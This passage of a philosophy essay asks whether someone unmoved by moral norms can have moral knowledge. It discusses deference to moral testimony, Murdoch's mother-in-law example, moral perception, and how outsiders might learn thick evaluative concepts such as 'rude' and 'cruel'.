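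Urkel passes Hills's tests and Ursula fails most of them. Ursula seems to do better on Sliwa's account, since she can tell right from wrong without looking it up. According to *Idealization in moral understanding* (2025), Sliwa counts even a gut feeling that something is wrong as moral understanding. If so, someone unmoved by the norms will lack a kind of understanding that Ursula has all the time.

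But someone unmoved by moral norms could do everything Urkel does. Howell says only that nothing strikes Urkel as wrong, not that he is indifferent to morality, but Urkel's method would work even if he didn't care. He has to take a few starting points from other people, such as that hurting people is wrong, and everything he believes then rests on someone's word. Howell remarks that everyone's reasons run out somewhere, and he isn't sure that intuitions are a better place to stop. Intuitions do have the advantage that they can help catch mistakes. If someone gave Urkel a false starting point, he would apply it consistently for years, whereas Ursula might well feel that something was wrong the first time.

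### Google Morals

Howell is happy to rely on Google Maps to get around New York. He imagines an equally reliable app for moral questions, called Google Morals, and thinks there would be something wrong with using it. His character Gary wants to do the right thing but trusts neither his intuitions nor his ability to study ethics, so he looks up every moral question in the app and acts on the answer.

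Howell thinks the problem is Gary's character, though he doesn't blame Gary for asking and accepts that Gary can know the answers. If the app tells Gary to visit his sick aunt and he goes, his visit shows that he wants to do right, but not that he is kind. For Howell, a virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and actions have to fit together. Gary may know that he should help the needy but have no desire to do it. He may not "see" that helping them is right the way most people do, and the belief may be unconnected to anything else he thinks.

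Hills replies that beliefs formed in other ways can be just as isolated, and that taking someone's word could be a first step towards virtue. Both can be right, since Howell describes what Gary lacks now and Hills describes what he might acquire later. If Howell is right, a person can have moral knowledge and remain entirely unmoved by it, and people can be uneasy about Gary without doubting that he knows what he ought to do.

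### Finding someone to ask

In *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath gave a different explanation of the unease, which she developed in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). If there are moral facts that are hard to discover, some people should be better than others at discovering them, and consulting those people should be no odder than consulting a geographer. McGrath thinks it seems odd partly because nobody can check the experts independently. Anyone can test a weather forecaster by going outside the next day, but to test her friend on hard moral questions, Eleanor would have to answer them herself.

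Sliwa answers that patients don't test their doctors on controversial medical questions either. And if Eleanor can't check her friend's judgement, she can't check her own, so the lack of a check is no reason to prefer her own. Howell adds that Eleanor could test her friend on questions she can answer herself and then trust her on others. He also imagines a man with amnesia. If the man finds out that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should probably believe it again. But if he finds out that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him just to readopt that view, even though he has no special reason to doubt his former self. So the difficulty of finding an expert can't explain all of the unease.

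These problems are more serious for someone unmoved by the norms, because he has fewer moral judgements of his own to test an adviser with. Sliwa compares people ignorant of basic moral truths to someone with severe colour blindness, who can trust almost anybody about colours because almost anybody sees them better than he does. The comparison works for pulling hair, but less well if everyone around him shares the same mistake, as guests might about the cleaner and the back stairs. He could ask people to recommend a good adviser, but they might recommend the wrong person, as Mencius's village would have done by recommending the village worthy.

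### The case for deferring

Sliwa thinks philosophers find deference strange because they think about strange examples. In one, Sam sees a child drowning, can't decide whether to ruin his new suit to save the child, and phones a friend to ask. It is disturbing that Sam needed to ask, but given that he did, phoning was the best thing he could have done. In a more ordinary example, Tom and Sara wonder whether it would be fair to ask his richer parents for more money towards their wedding. They would benefit if it were fair, so they ask someone who wouldn't. Thinking further by themselves might just give them time to find excuses.

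People also defer to those who notice more than they do. Karen Jones, in an example Hills repeats, describes a man called Peter who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising its subtler kinds. Jones thinks he should believe women who tell him that certain men are sexist, even when he can't see why they say so.

Lewis (2020) argues that explanations like Sliwa's, even in combination, don't cover every troubling case. Gary seems to be one such case, at least if he uses the app on easy and uncontroversial questions as well as hard ones. His motive is good, and the app is reliable in Howell's story.

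In *A defense of moral deference*, Enoch (2014) goes further and claims that deferring is sometimes a duty. As *Moral Deference* summarises the argument, people must minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. Suppose Eleanor gets such questions right seven times out of ten, and has good reason to think her friend is right nine times out of ten. If she relies on her own judgement instead of her friend's, she triples her risk of doing wrong, and animals or people may suffer because she wanted to think for herself.

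This is a strong argument for doing what the friend recommends, but it doesn't require Eleanor to believe her. Howell distinguishes deferring in action from deferring in belief. He wears the shirt his wife recommends without forming any opinion about how it looks. Eleanor could likewise give up meat as a precaution and remain undecided about whether eating it is wrong. She would then have no moral belief about meat that could count as knowledge.

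Enoch admits that deference is still "fishy". He explains this by pointing to the emotions that go with moral judgements, which people feel about particular wrongs rather than about wrongness as such. Someone who has seen a slaughterhouse may pity the calves, whereas Eleanor has heard only that eating meat is wrong and has nothing in particular to be upset about. But someone who wouldn't have pitied the calves anyway doesn't lose that emotional response by deferring.

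An unmoved person who defers can still fall short in other ways. Sliwa (2016) argues that an action has moral worth if the person knows it is right and does it out of concern for doing right. Eleanor could meet both conditions by relying on her friend, if the friend's word gave her knowledge. The indifferent Kevin has the knowledge but not the concern. Harman holds that people deserve blame when they act wrongly because they care too little about what really matters, even if they believe they are acting rightly. Kevin's knowledge therefore wouldn't excuse him if he failed the student after all.

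### Telling, explaining and pointing

Ned is nine. At lunch he imitates a classmate's stammer and everyone at the table laughs. He likes being funny and doesn't care how the other boy feels.

A teacher tells Ned that it is wrong to make fun of a stammer. If Ned believes her, he can know this in the same way that Kevin knows he shouldn't fail the student. But Ned may take her to mean only that she will keep him in at break if he does it. Even if he understands her, he can't tell from the rule whether it is also wrong to make fun of a lisp, or to join in when a friend jokes about his own stammer and wants him to.

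Harman discusses a simpler case. Her toddler sometimes hits an older sister, and the parents tell the toddler that hitting isn't nice. Harman thinks the child learns this from what they say. She considers the objection that the child may instead work it out from seeing that people get upset. The parents' words would then have helped her gain the knowledge, but it wouldn't be based on them. Ned is less likely to learn in this second way, because other people's distress doesn't strike him as a reason to stop, so he depends more on his teacher's word than a kinder boy would.

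A second teacher tells him that it is wrong because it humiliates the boy for something he can't help. Jones and Schroeter (2014) observe that people have weaker doubts about moral testimony when the speaker also gives the reason. Ned can now work out that he shouldn't imitate a lisp or a limp either, and explain this to a friend. With practice, he might pass all of Hills's tests.

Ned might still treat humiliation as just the correct answer to why mockery is wrong. Dishaw argues in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that, besides understanding why a moral claim is true, people can understand how a fact supports an action. Ned may know that humiliation makes mockery wrong without seeing how the boy's humiliation counts against the joke he is about to make. Or he may see this clearly and make the joke anyway. It would be hard to tell which from his behaviour.

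A third teacher says, "Look at his face." She hasn't made a moral claim, so Ned has nothing to defer to. A kinder boy might look and see at once that he had been cruel. Some philosophers object that nobody can see this without already having some moral knowledge. *Moral Perception without (Prior) Moral Knowledge* (2018) replies that if people do need such knowledge, they could have got that by perception too. But Ned may see only that the other boy has gone red and stopped eating, which will please Ned if he wanted to upset him.

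Ned has some evidence of his own about why this matters. Harman thinks that experiencing how bad your own pain is gives you evidence that other people's pain matters too. The teacher could remind Ned of the day everyone laughed at his haircut. But Ned may remember it vividly and conclude only that being laughed at is bad for him.

If the first teacher has already told Ned that humiliating people is wrong, he can infer from what he sees that he has done wrong. He also notices things the other two teachers left out, such as that the boy had started to blush before anyone laughed. Ned could learn to recognise humiliation from such signs, as a doctor can learn to read an X-ray without being fond of the patient. But a junior doctor looks at many X-rays with a senior doctor who points out which shadows matter. Ned would need someone to do the same for him with faces, and he has no reason of his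 own to keep looking at them.

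## A mother-in-law who behaves well and comes to see better

Ned can look at a hurt boy's face and not mind what he sees. The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch (1919–1999) imagined a mother-in-law with nearly the opposite problem, who means well and behaves perfectly but misjudges her daughter-in-law for a long time.

In "The Idea of Perfection", an essay in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Murdoch describes a mother-in-law, M, who feels hostile to her daughter-in-law, D. Maden (2024) quotes the essay at length in *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law*. M thinks D is good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar, sometimes rude and always tiresomely juvenile. She dislikes D's accent and clothes, and feels that her son has married beneath him. But M is a very correct person, so she "behaves beautifully" to D throughout and never lets her opinion show.

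M could have nursed this grievance for the rest of her life, but she tells herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. As she keeps observing, she gradually comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, spontaneous rather than undignified, and youthful rather than childish.

Murdoch adds that D may have moved away or died by this time, so M has no chance to treat her differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* explains that she wanted this detail because many British moral philosophers of the period thought people's inner lives mattered morally only when they led to choices and actions. Murdoch thought M had done something morally good even though nobody else could have observed it.

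### Whether M has learned anything

M has certainly changed her mind, but she may not have gained knowledge. R. M. Hare, whose account of moral language Murdoch rejected, thought that a word like "rude" joins a description to an evaluation that the speaker adds. On his view, M knew all along that D laughs loudly, uses first names and comes in without knocking, and she has merely stopped disapproving. Murdoch only supposes that M's new view is accurate. M might have talked herself into it to stay on good terms with her son.

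But M's old and new descriptions of D would lead her to expect different things. Suppose D called M by her first name the day they met. If that was insolence, D will probably take more care with people whose good opinion she wants. If it was friendliness, she will probably use first names with people she admires too. M could have found out which it was if she hadn't already made up her mind. So M could be wrong about D in much the way she could be wrong about a train time. Hare's view seems more plausible for "refreshing", since no amount of watching D would prove that her simplicity is refreshing rather than dull.

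M also learns that she has been unfair to D by holding against her something that wasn't a fault. This is moral knowledge in the plainest sense, and she gets it by finding out what D is like.

Murdoch mostly blames the "fat relentless ego" for mistakes like M's. A reviewer of the essay collection *Iris Murdoch, Philosopher* points out that class consciousness also helps to blind M, and that several contributors ask whether Murdoch neglected such social causes. These causes make M's mistake harder to correct, because if her friends all wince at D's accent too, none of them will tell her that she is being unfair.

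### What her niece could copy

Suppose M has a niece, Nora, who will soon have a sister-in-law she doesn't much like. Nora has noticed how well M gets along with D, so she copies M. She remembers birthdays, asks about the new job and never corrects anyone's grammar.

Nora would have copied the same behavior before M changed her mind as after. Kant's merchant showed that conduct doesn't reveal a person's motive, and M shows that it needn't reveal what a person knows either. Someone who sees only M's conduct can't learn from it what M has learned, because that didn't change how she behaves.

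In real life, how M saw D would probably make some difference to how she behaved. Confucius said that the look on one's face was the difficult part, and few people could keep up a perfect performance for years. Good manners also don't settle what advice to give. If D asked whether she should give up her job when the baby came, the old M might have told her to without a second thought, because she had never supposed that D was any good at the job. Murdoch thought that how people habitually attend to others shapes such decisions in advance, so that by the moment of choice "most of the business of choosing is already over".

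So Nora might eventually notice that her aunt had changed, but she would have to look at D to find out what her aunt had learned.

### Seeing that something is wrong

Murdoch describes M's progress as a change of vision, and many philosophers think that people can see moral facts in a fairly literal sense, which they call moral perception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* compares it to a woman seeing a cat on a mat. Her experience directly justifies her saying that the cat is there, and on this view sensory experience can justify moral beliefs in a similar way.

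The best-known example is from *The Nature of Morality* (1977), where Gilbert Harman (not the Harman who wrote about moral testimony) imagines coming round a corner and seeing some young people pour petrol over a cat and set it alight. A passer-by can see that this is wrong without having to work it out.

Harman then questioned what such an observation shows. He compared the passer-by with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The proton helps explain why the physicist saw a trail. But Harman argued that we can explain why the passer-by thought the act wrong by her moral outlook and what the young people did, without supposing that the act really was wrong. A boy raised on the code of the street sees a scuffed shoe as an outrage just as quickly, and we explain his reaction by his upbringing.

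Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, thinks that people perceive wrongness. He calls colours and shapes "perceptual" because the senses present them directly. Wrongness, he thinks, is only "perceptible", because people perceive it by perceiving the things that make an act wrong, such as the flames and the animal's screams. Similarly, they see that a man is angry by seeing his red face and hearing his voice. Audi compares this to doing one thing by doing another, as when someone lights a room by pressing a switch.

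This gives Audi an answer to the worry about causes. The burning causes the passer-by's experience, and if it also makes the act wrong, the wrongness needn't have any further effect on her eyes. Harman could fairly reply that Audi has assumed that burning a cat is wrong, which the observation was supposed to establish. But that objection applies mainly to people who doubt that anything is wrong. Audi can still answer someone who accepts that some acts are wrong and asks how the passer-by knew that this was one of them.

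M's case is different, because she looks at D for years without seeing what D is like. In *Iris Murdoch*, Gomes distinguishes two senses of "moral vision", seeing moral things (as colour vision is seeing colours) and seeing in a moral way (as blurry vision is seeing blurrily). He thinks neither quite captures Murdoch's view. M learns to apply ordinary words to D, such as "spontaneous", and Murdoch thought self-absorption could keep someone from seeing even a blade of grass. M needs to see D accurately, which takes effort. Bergqvist (2018), in *Moral Perception, Thick Concepts and Perspectivalism*, quotes Murdoch as saying that this discernment comes "not simply of opening one's eyes" but of moral discipline.

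### Kindness as a sensitivity

John McDowell, who acknowledged a debt to Murdoch, thought virtue was almost entirely a matter of seeing well. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell 1979) starts from the fact that we can rely on a kind person to act kindly when the situation requires it. She is aware of what the situation requires and acts for that reason, not from blind habit. Her kindness is therefore a reliable sensitivity to such requirements, which McDowell calls "a sort of perceptual capacity", and what she learns through it counts as knowledge. She needn't have the word "kind" and may think only that this is the thing to do.

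Suppose she is about to leave for a party when a friend rings in tears, and she stays to talk. On McDowell's account, she sees her friend's trouble as the fact that matters. It silences the attractions of the party rather than outweighing them, so for the moment they give her no reason to go. A woman who stays but keeps thinking about the party does the same thing without fully sharing this view of the situation.

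McDowell concludes that anyone who sees a situation exactly as a virtuous person does will act as she would. If someone seems to see it that way and still goes to the party, a desire must have clouded his appreciation of the situation. McDowell also holds that a person isn't kind if he needs a further incentive to act kindly, such as a good reputation. So on his view Beth, who shows respect to please her landlord, doesn't see what Clara sees, however well she behaves.

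The obvious objection is that people learn how things are through perception, but also need a desire before they act on it. The kind woman knows that her friend is upset and also cares about her friends, and anyone could know that the friend is upset without caring.

McDowell replies that caring about friends would explain only why she might comfort one on some occasion, even when she ought to be doing something else. To explain why her friend's trouble stood out that evening from everything else she knew, we need her whole conception of how to live. McDowell thinks that nobody could write this down as a set of rules, and that we can grasp it only by coming to see particular situations as she does. So we can't remove her caring and leave her view of the situation unchanged.

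McDowell may be right about the kind woman, but it doesn't follow that an indifferent person couldn't reach the same verdicts in another way. His talk of clouding also fits temptation better than indifference. A man who longs to go to the party has a motive for not dwelling on his friend's trouble, but a man who cares about neither the party nor the trouble has nothing to cloud his view. McDowell would have to say that this second man never had a clear view, and would need some other explanation of why not. He allows in a footnote that someone can appreciate what a way of thinking is like from inside without sharing it, if it is close enough to her own. That might help Nora, who presumably cares about somebody, more than a person who has never cared about anyone.

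Setiya (2013), in *Murdoch on the Sovereignty of Good*, doesn't think that what people see in this way has to be a demand for action. This fits M's case, since she may have nothing left to do for D. But he too reads Murdoch as holding that a full grasp of the facts would move a rational person. One objection is that someone could use a moral word competently and be unmoved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Setiya answers that Murdoch distinguished two senses of knowing what a word means, ordinary competence and a much deeper understanding. Someone who uses the word "hurt" correctly but feels nothing has only the ordinary competence.

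This is a good answer only if we can recognise the deeper understanding by something other than its power to move people. Otherwise nobody could find a counterexample. The natural test is whether people who are moved notice things that others miss.

### Perception or quick inference

In *Doubts about Moral Perception*, Väyrynen (2018) questions whether people see moral properties at all. He allows that training and belief may change how other things look to people, but thinks the usual moral examples have a simpler explanation. The passer-by sees the flames, already believes that torturing animals is wrong, and draws the conclusion out of habit, without noticing the inference. How immediate her judgement feels depends on her moral beliefs and training, and on how readily the sight triggers her usual reaction. The boy with the scuffed shoe makes an equally fast inference from a bad premise.

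Defenders of moral perception ask what the inference is supposed to be. *Moral perception and its rivals* (2018) considers other accounts of how people get moral knowledge and concludes that they look less plausible the more closely one examines them. It is easy to supply a premise about torturing animals, but much harder to find one that would let M infer that D is "spontaneous" from her loud laugh and use of first names, since plenty of people who do both are just rude.

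People can also learn to tell things apart without knowing how they do it. Noordhof, in *Evaluative Perception as Response Dependent Representation* (2018), gives the example of chicken sexers, who sort chicks into male and female without being conscious of the precise cues they rely on, and so couldn't state a premise about those cues. But Väyrynen needn't insist on a premise. He also speaks more loosely of habitual "transitions in thought", which leaves the two sides closer than they first seemed.

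It may not matter for Nora's purposes who is right. Lyons, in *Perception and Intuition of Evaluative Properties*, thinks that people probably intuit evaluative properties, meaning roughly that they know without knowing how. But Lyons also thinks their beliefs are about as well supported as if they had literally perceived those properties. Faraci (2014), in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception*, argues that showing that people can perceive moral properties would be only half of explaining moral knowledge as a kind of perceptual knowledge.

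Väyrynen's account does make it easier to credit someone unmoved by the norms with moral knowledge. If Väyrynen is right, Ned, who has to infer from what his teacher told him that he did wrong, judges in much the same way as everyone else, only more slowly.

### Whether one has to feel in order to see

Some philosophers think that emotions are like perceptions. *Armchair Evaluative Knowledge and Sentimental Perceptualism* quotes an example in which an onlooker feels indignant at the harsh punishment of a toddler. In feeling indignant, she has the impression that the punishment is unjust, much as she has the impression that a cat is on a mat when she sees it there. If emotions are like this, someone incapable of indignation lacks one kind of evidence about injustice. But he could have other kinds, and emotions also mislead, as when M's irritation made D seem insolent to her just as vividly.

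A more modest claim is that emotion directs attention. In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), Ronald de Sousa described emotions as patterns of salience, which make some things stand out more than others. A frightened man hears every creak on the stairs. Nobody can attend to everything that happens over lunch, and emotion makes us notice some of it before we have decided what to look for. Emotion also sustains attention. A woman worried about a friend keeps wondering about an odd remark long after everyone else has forgotten it.

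M's jealousy also directed her attention, towards every vowel D mispronounced. So to see another person well, someone's attention has to be directed by the right sort of emotion. Panizza, in *Attention in Iris Murdoch (1919–1999)*, explains that Murdoch calls attention loving because it is driven by a desire to see the object as it is.

On the other hand, reading faces can be compared to reading X-rays. Radiologists improve by finding out which patients were ill, and an unmoved person could presumably learn to recognise hurt feelings from similar feedback.

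Suppose that M's son makes a joke at Sunday lunch about the way D says "serviette". Everyone laughs, but D laughs slightly late. Then she becomes bright and talkative, and starts clearing plates before people have finished. M, who is by now fond of D, was half watching her when the joke began and sees at once that it hurt her.

Victor, a friend of the family, plays poker for a living and doesn't care whether D is hurt. But he has spent twenty years learning to tell a real smile from a forced one, and he notices D's late laugh before M does. He could also explain what gave D away, which M probably couldn't. If he knows that it is unkind to hurt someone for a laugh, he can tell that this joke was unkind. So a person can see that a joke has hurt someone without feeling anything for her.

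Victor's skill at reading faces depends on conditions that lunch doesn't provide. When his poker opponents eventually turn over their cards, he finds out whether he read them correctly. If he asks D whether she is all right, she will say that she is fine. She may tell M the truth in the kitchen, because people tend to confide in those who care about them. Over the years M will therefore get more chances than Victor to correct mistakes about how D feels, unless he learns to seem concerned. Victor also reads faces at work because he can win money by doing so, and he may well not be paying attention at lunch.

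Even a skilled observer may miss what he isn't looking for. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), the psychologists Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small nodules, and added a picture of a gorilla many times the size of a nodule. Twenty didn't report it, although eye-tracking showed that more than half of those twenty had looked straight at it. Similarly, if someone paid Victor to watch D for signs of distress, he would do it well, but he might not notice that D's father, who is also at the table and also says "serviette", has stopped talking.

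M might also miss the father, because she is fond of D and is watching her. Affection for one person can narrow attention as much as a set task can. The guest most likely to notice him is one who cares whether anyone there is unhappy.

Someone unmoved by the norms could try to copy this by telling himself to look out for anything that might matter to anyone present. He could learn a good deal about what matters to people from novels and from people's complaints, and a con man must know much of it already. But keeping watch like this would be tiring, and he would need some reason to continue when he had nothing to gain.

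### What Nora would still lack

Nora copies M's conduct and so learns how to treat an in-law she doesn't like. She doesn't learn what D or her own sister-in-law is like, and she has no reason to suspect that her dislike is unfair. Her good behaviour may even reassure her, as the villagers' approval reassured the village worthy.

M also asked whether the fault lay in herself and then looked again, and she could tell Nora this. Nora could copy that too, for a selfish reason. An employer who turns down good applicants because of their accents loses money, so she has a motive to catch herself being a snob. I see no reason why she shouldn't succeed.

 

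Murdoch would probably answer that an employer's interest in applicants isn't the "just and loving gaze" she had in mind. Bergqvist (2019), in *Companions in Love*, likewise thinks that loving attention to a particular person involves more than working out which general concepts apply to her. An employer could describe D correctly in every respect and still not regard her as M now does. But this seems to be a difference in how the employer relates to D, and it is hard to name a fact about D that the employer would therefore have to miss.

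So someone who didn't care about D could still learn what M knows, given enough practice and some other reason to look at her. M had no other reason, since her manners were already perfect, nobody had complained, and D may have been dead. A person who wanted only to behave well, or to seem to, would have had no reason to look again.

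## An outsider who learns a community's evaluative word

M already knew how to use words such as "vulgar" and "spontaneous" and only had to find out which of them fitted her daughter-in-law. A newcomer to a community must also learn how to use its words, and she may not care about whatever the community uses them to protect.

Suppose an ethnographer called Ingrid spends a year in a fishing village and writes down what people there call rude. It is rude to return a borrowed pot empty, or to return it full of soup the next morning, but not to return it full in spring. It is also rude to offer a neighbour money for a lift in his boat. Ingrid thinks none of this matters, and follows the rules only so that people will keep talking to her. Then a man mends his neighbour's roof, and the neighbour sends him a bottle of whisky the same evening. Can Ingrid tell whether the village will call this rude?

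If she has only her list, she may guess wrong, because a present usually seems polite. She will do better if she has noticed that the villagers hate it when a neighbour treats them like a business contact. Returning a pot empty treats its owner like a shop that hires out pots, and repaying a favour within hours suggests that one can't bear to owe a neighbour anything. So the gift of whisky is rude, although nobody would mind if the same man paid a roofer from the town on the day of the work.

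Philosophers call concepts such as rude, cruel and kind "thick" because people use them both to describe an act and to evaluate it. Bernard Williams introduced the label in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). "Good" and "wrong" express thin concepts, since calling an act wrong tells a hearer little about what happened. If Ingrid could learn to apply the village's thick words to new acts just by copying, someone unmoved by a community's norms could master much of its moral vocabulary.

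### McDowell's argument

John McDowell discussed outsiders like Ingrid in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), where he argued against non-cognitivism, the view that moral statements mainly express attitudes rather than beliefs. Hare, for example, explained "rude" as a description plus the speaker's disapproval. McDowell pointed out that if this were right, Ingrid should be able to learn to spot what the word describes and ignore the disapproval. He doubted that outsiders could always do this.

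Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* both set out the argument as an attack on the two-part explanation. Applied to imitation, it runs roughly as follows:

1. To apply an evaluative word correctly to new acts, a person must pick up what unites the acts it applies to.
2. The acts that some of these words apply to have nothing in common that anyone could state without evaluating them.
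3. Someone who makes no attempt to see why a community groups these acts together can go only by features that she could state without evaluating.
4. So she can't reliably predict which new acts the community will call by that word.

McDowell remarks in passing that "there need be no difficulty" about predicting what people will admire without admiring it oneself, so he doesn't require Ingrid to share the villagers' values. He only doubts that she could predict what they will admire without even trying to make sense of their admiration.

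Some evaluative words would be easy for Ingrid to learn. In *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, Croom repeats Allan Gibbard's example of an imaginary people, the Kumi, who call an act "gopa" when someone kills an outsider in the face of danger, and who glory in such acts. Ingrid could learn to predict their use of "gopa" in a week, however much the killings appalled her. McDowell's position requires only that some evaluative words be unlike "gopa", whereas Hare's requires that all of them be like it, so Blomberg thinks the burden of proof is on Hare.

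### Acts with nothing else in common

Philosophers call a word "shapeless" if the acts it applies to share no feature that can be described without evaluating them. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes Margaret Little's example of cruelty. One can be cruel by kicking a dog, mocking someone who is easily hurt, or forgetting to ask a friend to a party. These acts hardly look alike, and the last needn't be deliberate.

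Deciding whether an act is cruel can require judging whether its purpose is worth the pain, which is an evaluation. A doctor who performs a spinal tap may cause more pain than someone who forgets an invitation, but she isn't cruel. One could say that cruel acts cause unnecessary pain, and that the pain of a spinal tap is necessary, but then one has to decide what the pain must be necessary for. A football coach who makes boys run until they are sick may think it necessary for winning the league. People who call him cruel don't dispute this, but they think that winning the league isn't worth making the boys suffer.

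Other words seem to work in the same way. Roberts (2011) points out in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that it can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, but also to interrupt someone who is about to make an embarrassing mistake. Croom imagines a man in a hospital who slaps crying babies to quieten them so that he can read in peace. The man shows strength and determination in the face of conflict, but nobody would call him courageous.

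If one act is cruel and another isn't, they must also differ in some other way, such as what the victim felt or what the agent knew. Philosophers say that the evaluative supervenes on the non-evaluative. McDowell accepts this, but sees that it doesn't guarantee a non-evaluative feature shared by all cruel acts. Similarly, if one stew is delicious and another isn't, they must differ in what went into them or how long they cooked, but it doesn't follow that all delicious meals share an ingredient.

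These examples show that the first descriptions people think of don't work, but a better one might. McDowell claims only to remove a prejudice against the idea that evaluative words are shapeless, not to prove it. Roberts, whose own account of thick concepts depends on shapelessness, says there is no knockdown argument for or against it.

### Imagining a concern and having it

Hare thought the argument was very weak. In a passage that Blomberg quotes, he imagines being a "hard-bitten person" who can recognise the qualities that other people call kind but doesn't esteem them. When he meets someone with very similar qualities, he can predict that people who esteem such qualities will call her kind too, because he only has to be confident that *they* will esteem her.

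Blomberg replies that Hare assumes kind people resemble one another in some way one can describe without evaluating, which McDowell denies. That is a fair criticism of Hare's theory of meaning. But even if the theory is false, the hard-bitten man could predict what people will call kind by using what he knows about their concerns rather than a list of features.

Williams agreed with McDowell that one can't predict how a thick concept will be used by looking for non-evaluative features. But he thought an insightful observer could predict how a community will apply the concept "without actually sharing the values" behind it, as long as she grasped its evaluative point in imagination. For example, Ingrid can ask herself what would offend her if she hated the thought of a neighbour keeping accounts. Williams was elaborating on something McDowell had already allowed more than he was replying to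 him.

Blomberg rightly asks what grasping a point in imagination means, if it is neither accepting the point nor just learning a description that covers the same acts. A possible example is a father who finds trains dull but whose daughter loves them. In a toy shop, he can tell at once that she would prefer the plain grey engine with moving rods to the shiny red one with a smiling face. He has no formula for what she likes, and he still finds trains dull, but after looking at a lot of trains with her, he can look along the shelf as she would.

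The philosopher A. W. Moore distinguishes two ways of grasping a thick concept. Someone with a disengaged grasp can recognise when the concept applies and understand people who apply it. Someone with an engaged grasp is also prepared to apply it herself, because she shares the concerns and values that give it its point. An atheist who knows what would count as blasphemy has only a disengaged grasp of the concept. In *Thick concepts and reasons for action*, Davis (2022) similarly observes that she may have to admit that a remark is the kind of thing people call lewd, even though she doesn't disapprove of it.

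People who have left a strict church are good evidence that someone can apply an evaluative word to new cases without sharing the concern behind it. Thirty years later, such a person can usually tell which jokes would have shocked the congregation as blasphemous, including jokes about things nobody had invented when she left. Williams thought that people who step back from their traditional concepts and ask whether to go on using them may lose those concepts, and with them the knowledge they had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests instead that they may keep a concept but no longer have a use for it. That seems to describe the former churchgoer better, at least for recognising blasphemy.

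But she did once have the concern, so her case doesn't show that someone who never had it could manage. Ingrid falls between these two cases. She doesn't mind prompt repayment, but she would mind if a close friend sent her an invoice for dinner, and she can start from that reaction. Her outlook may be close enough to the villagers' for the kind of inside view McDowell allowed. Imagining a concern therefore seems enough to predict how people will use a word, provided the observer has cared about something similar.

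Explanation might partly make up for a lack of imagination. Pryor (2009), in *Thick concepts, reflection, and the loss of ethical knowledge*, argues that groups develop thick concepts because they already have an interest in regulating how people treat one another. He concludes that nobody can properly understand such a concept without grasping the group's reasons for singling out certain features. Ingrid could learn these reasons as she might learn the reasons for a tax. In the village, boats break down and people need help from neighbours who can't wait to be paid. Knowing this would help her with the whisky. It would help less with someone who says thank you a little too warmly, because the reasons for having a rule often don't settle which cases it covers.

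Knowing that the villagers would call something rude is also different from knowing that it is rude. An atheist will say that believers call a joke blasphemous, but he won't call it blasphemous himself, because he thinks nothing deserves that condemnation. Someone who is merely indifferent to suffering has no such objection to the word "cruel". She could say that it was cruel to leave someone off the guest list, but that she doesn't care. This sounds less odd than saying that an act was wrong but that she doesn't care, so even a motivational internalist might accept it. But she would still have to find out that cruelty is wrong, and she can't learn that just by being good at spotting cruelty.

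### Whether a word people can learn must have a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith deny that moral words are shapeless. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their arguments to answer them. The main argument is that people learn a word from a limited number of examples, yet can apply it to new cases. Jackson and his colleagues think the best explanation is that learners have come to recognize something the examples share, even if it is very complicated and nobody can say what it is.

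Wittgenstein suggested that games have no single feature in common, only a network of overlapping similarities. Jackson and his colleagues answer that this is still a pattern of a kind. If some games share one feature, others a second and the rest a third, then every game has at least one of the three. They also argue that words apply to things because of how the things are. If right acts followed no other pattern, it would be incredible that people apply the word "right" to them so consistently.

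Even so, Ingrid might not be able to find the pattern in the village's use of "rude" by studying pots and presents. Suppose someone who had never heard English spoken tried to learn from a printed list which words rhyme. She would find that "cough" rhymes with "off" but not with "bough", and that "bough" rhymes with "cow" but not with "low". The pattern is obvious to anyone who can hear the words. Likewise, what rude acts have in common may be obvious to someone who attends to what the villagers mind, but very hard to find for someone who doesn't. That person could still learn it eventually, as a deaf person can learn which words rhyme from a pronouncing dictionary.

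Tsu argues that people can learn a word even when the things it applies to have no feature in common. He cites the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one. On her theory, people learn most concepts from features that only the typical examples have. Tsu also points out that people apply the word "jade" consistently, even though it covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition.

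These replies defend shapelessness, but they make Ingrid's task look easier. If the villagers learned "rude" from typical cases, she can learn the same cases and judge how close a new one comes to them. Blomberg mentions Jonathan Dancy's argument that networks which learn from examples (as language models now do with such words) show how a natural creature could master a shapeless concept. But then an outsider might master one in the same way. Like chicken sexers, she wouldn't have to rely on features she could state.

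McDowell's best answer is probably that what counts as close to a typical case depends on what one cares about. The whisky resembles the soup in the pot, which was rude, but it also resembles a birthday present, which isn't. The villagers see at once which resemblance matters because they mind being paid back. Tsu makes a related point when he asks Jackson and his colleagues what measure of similarity they are using. McDowell's answer seems right about how the villagers judge, but Ingrid can learn which resemblances matter to them, just as the father learned which features of trains matter to his daughter.

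One of Tsu's examples suggests how an outsider could learn an evaluative word. A Chinese observer sees a grown man in colourful clothes dancing in front of his aged parents, and recognises an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such performances and notice everything they had in common without understanding why anyone would call them that. But he could ask, and be told that in the traditional story the man plays the child so that his parents won't feel old. Anyone who has had elderly parents can understand this, and can probably think of other things a son might do in the same spirit, whether or not he would do them himself.

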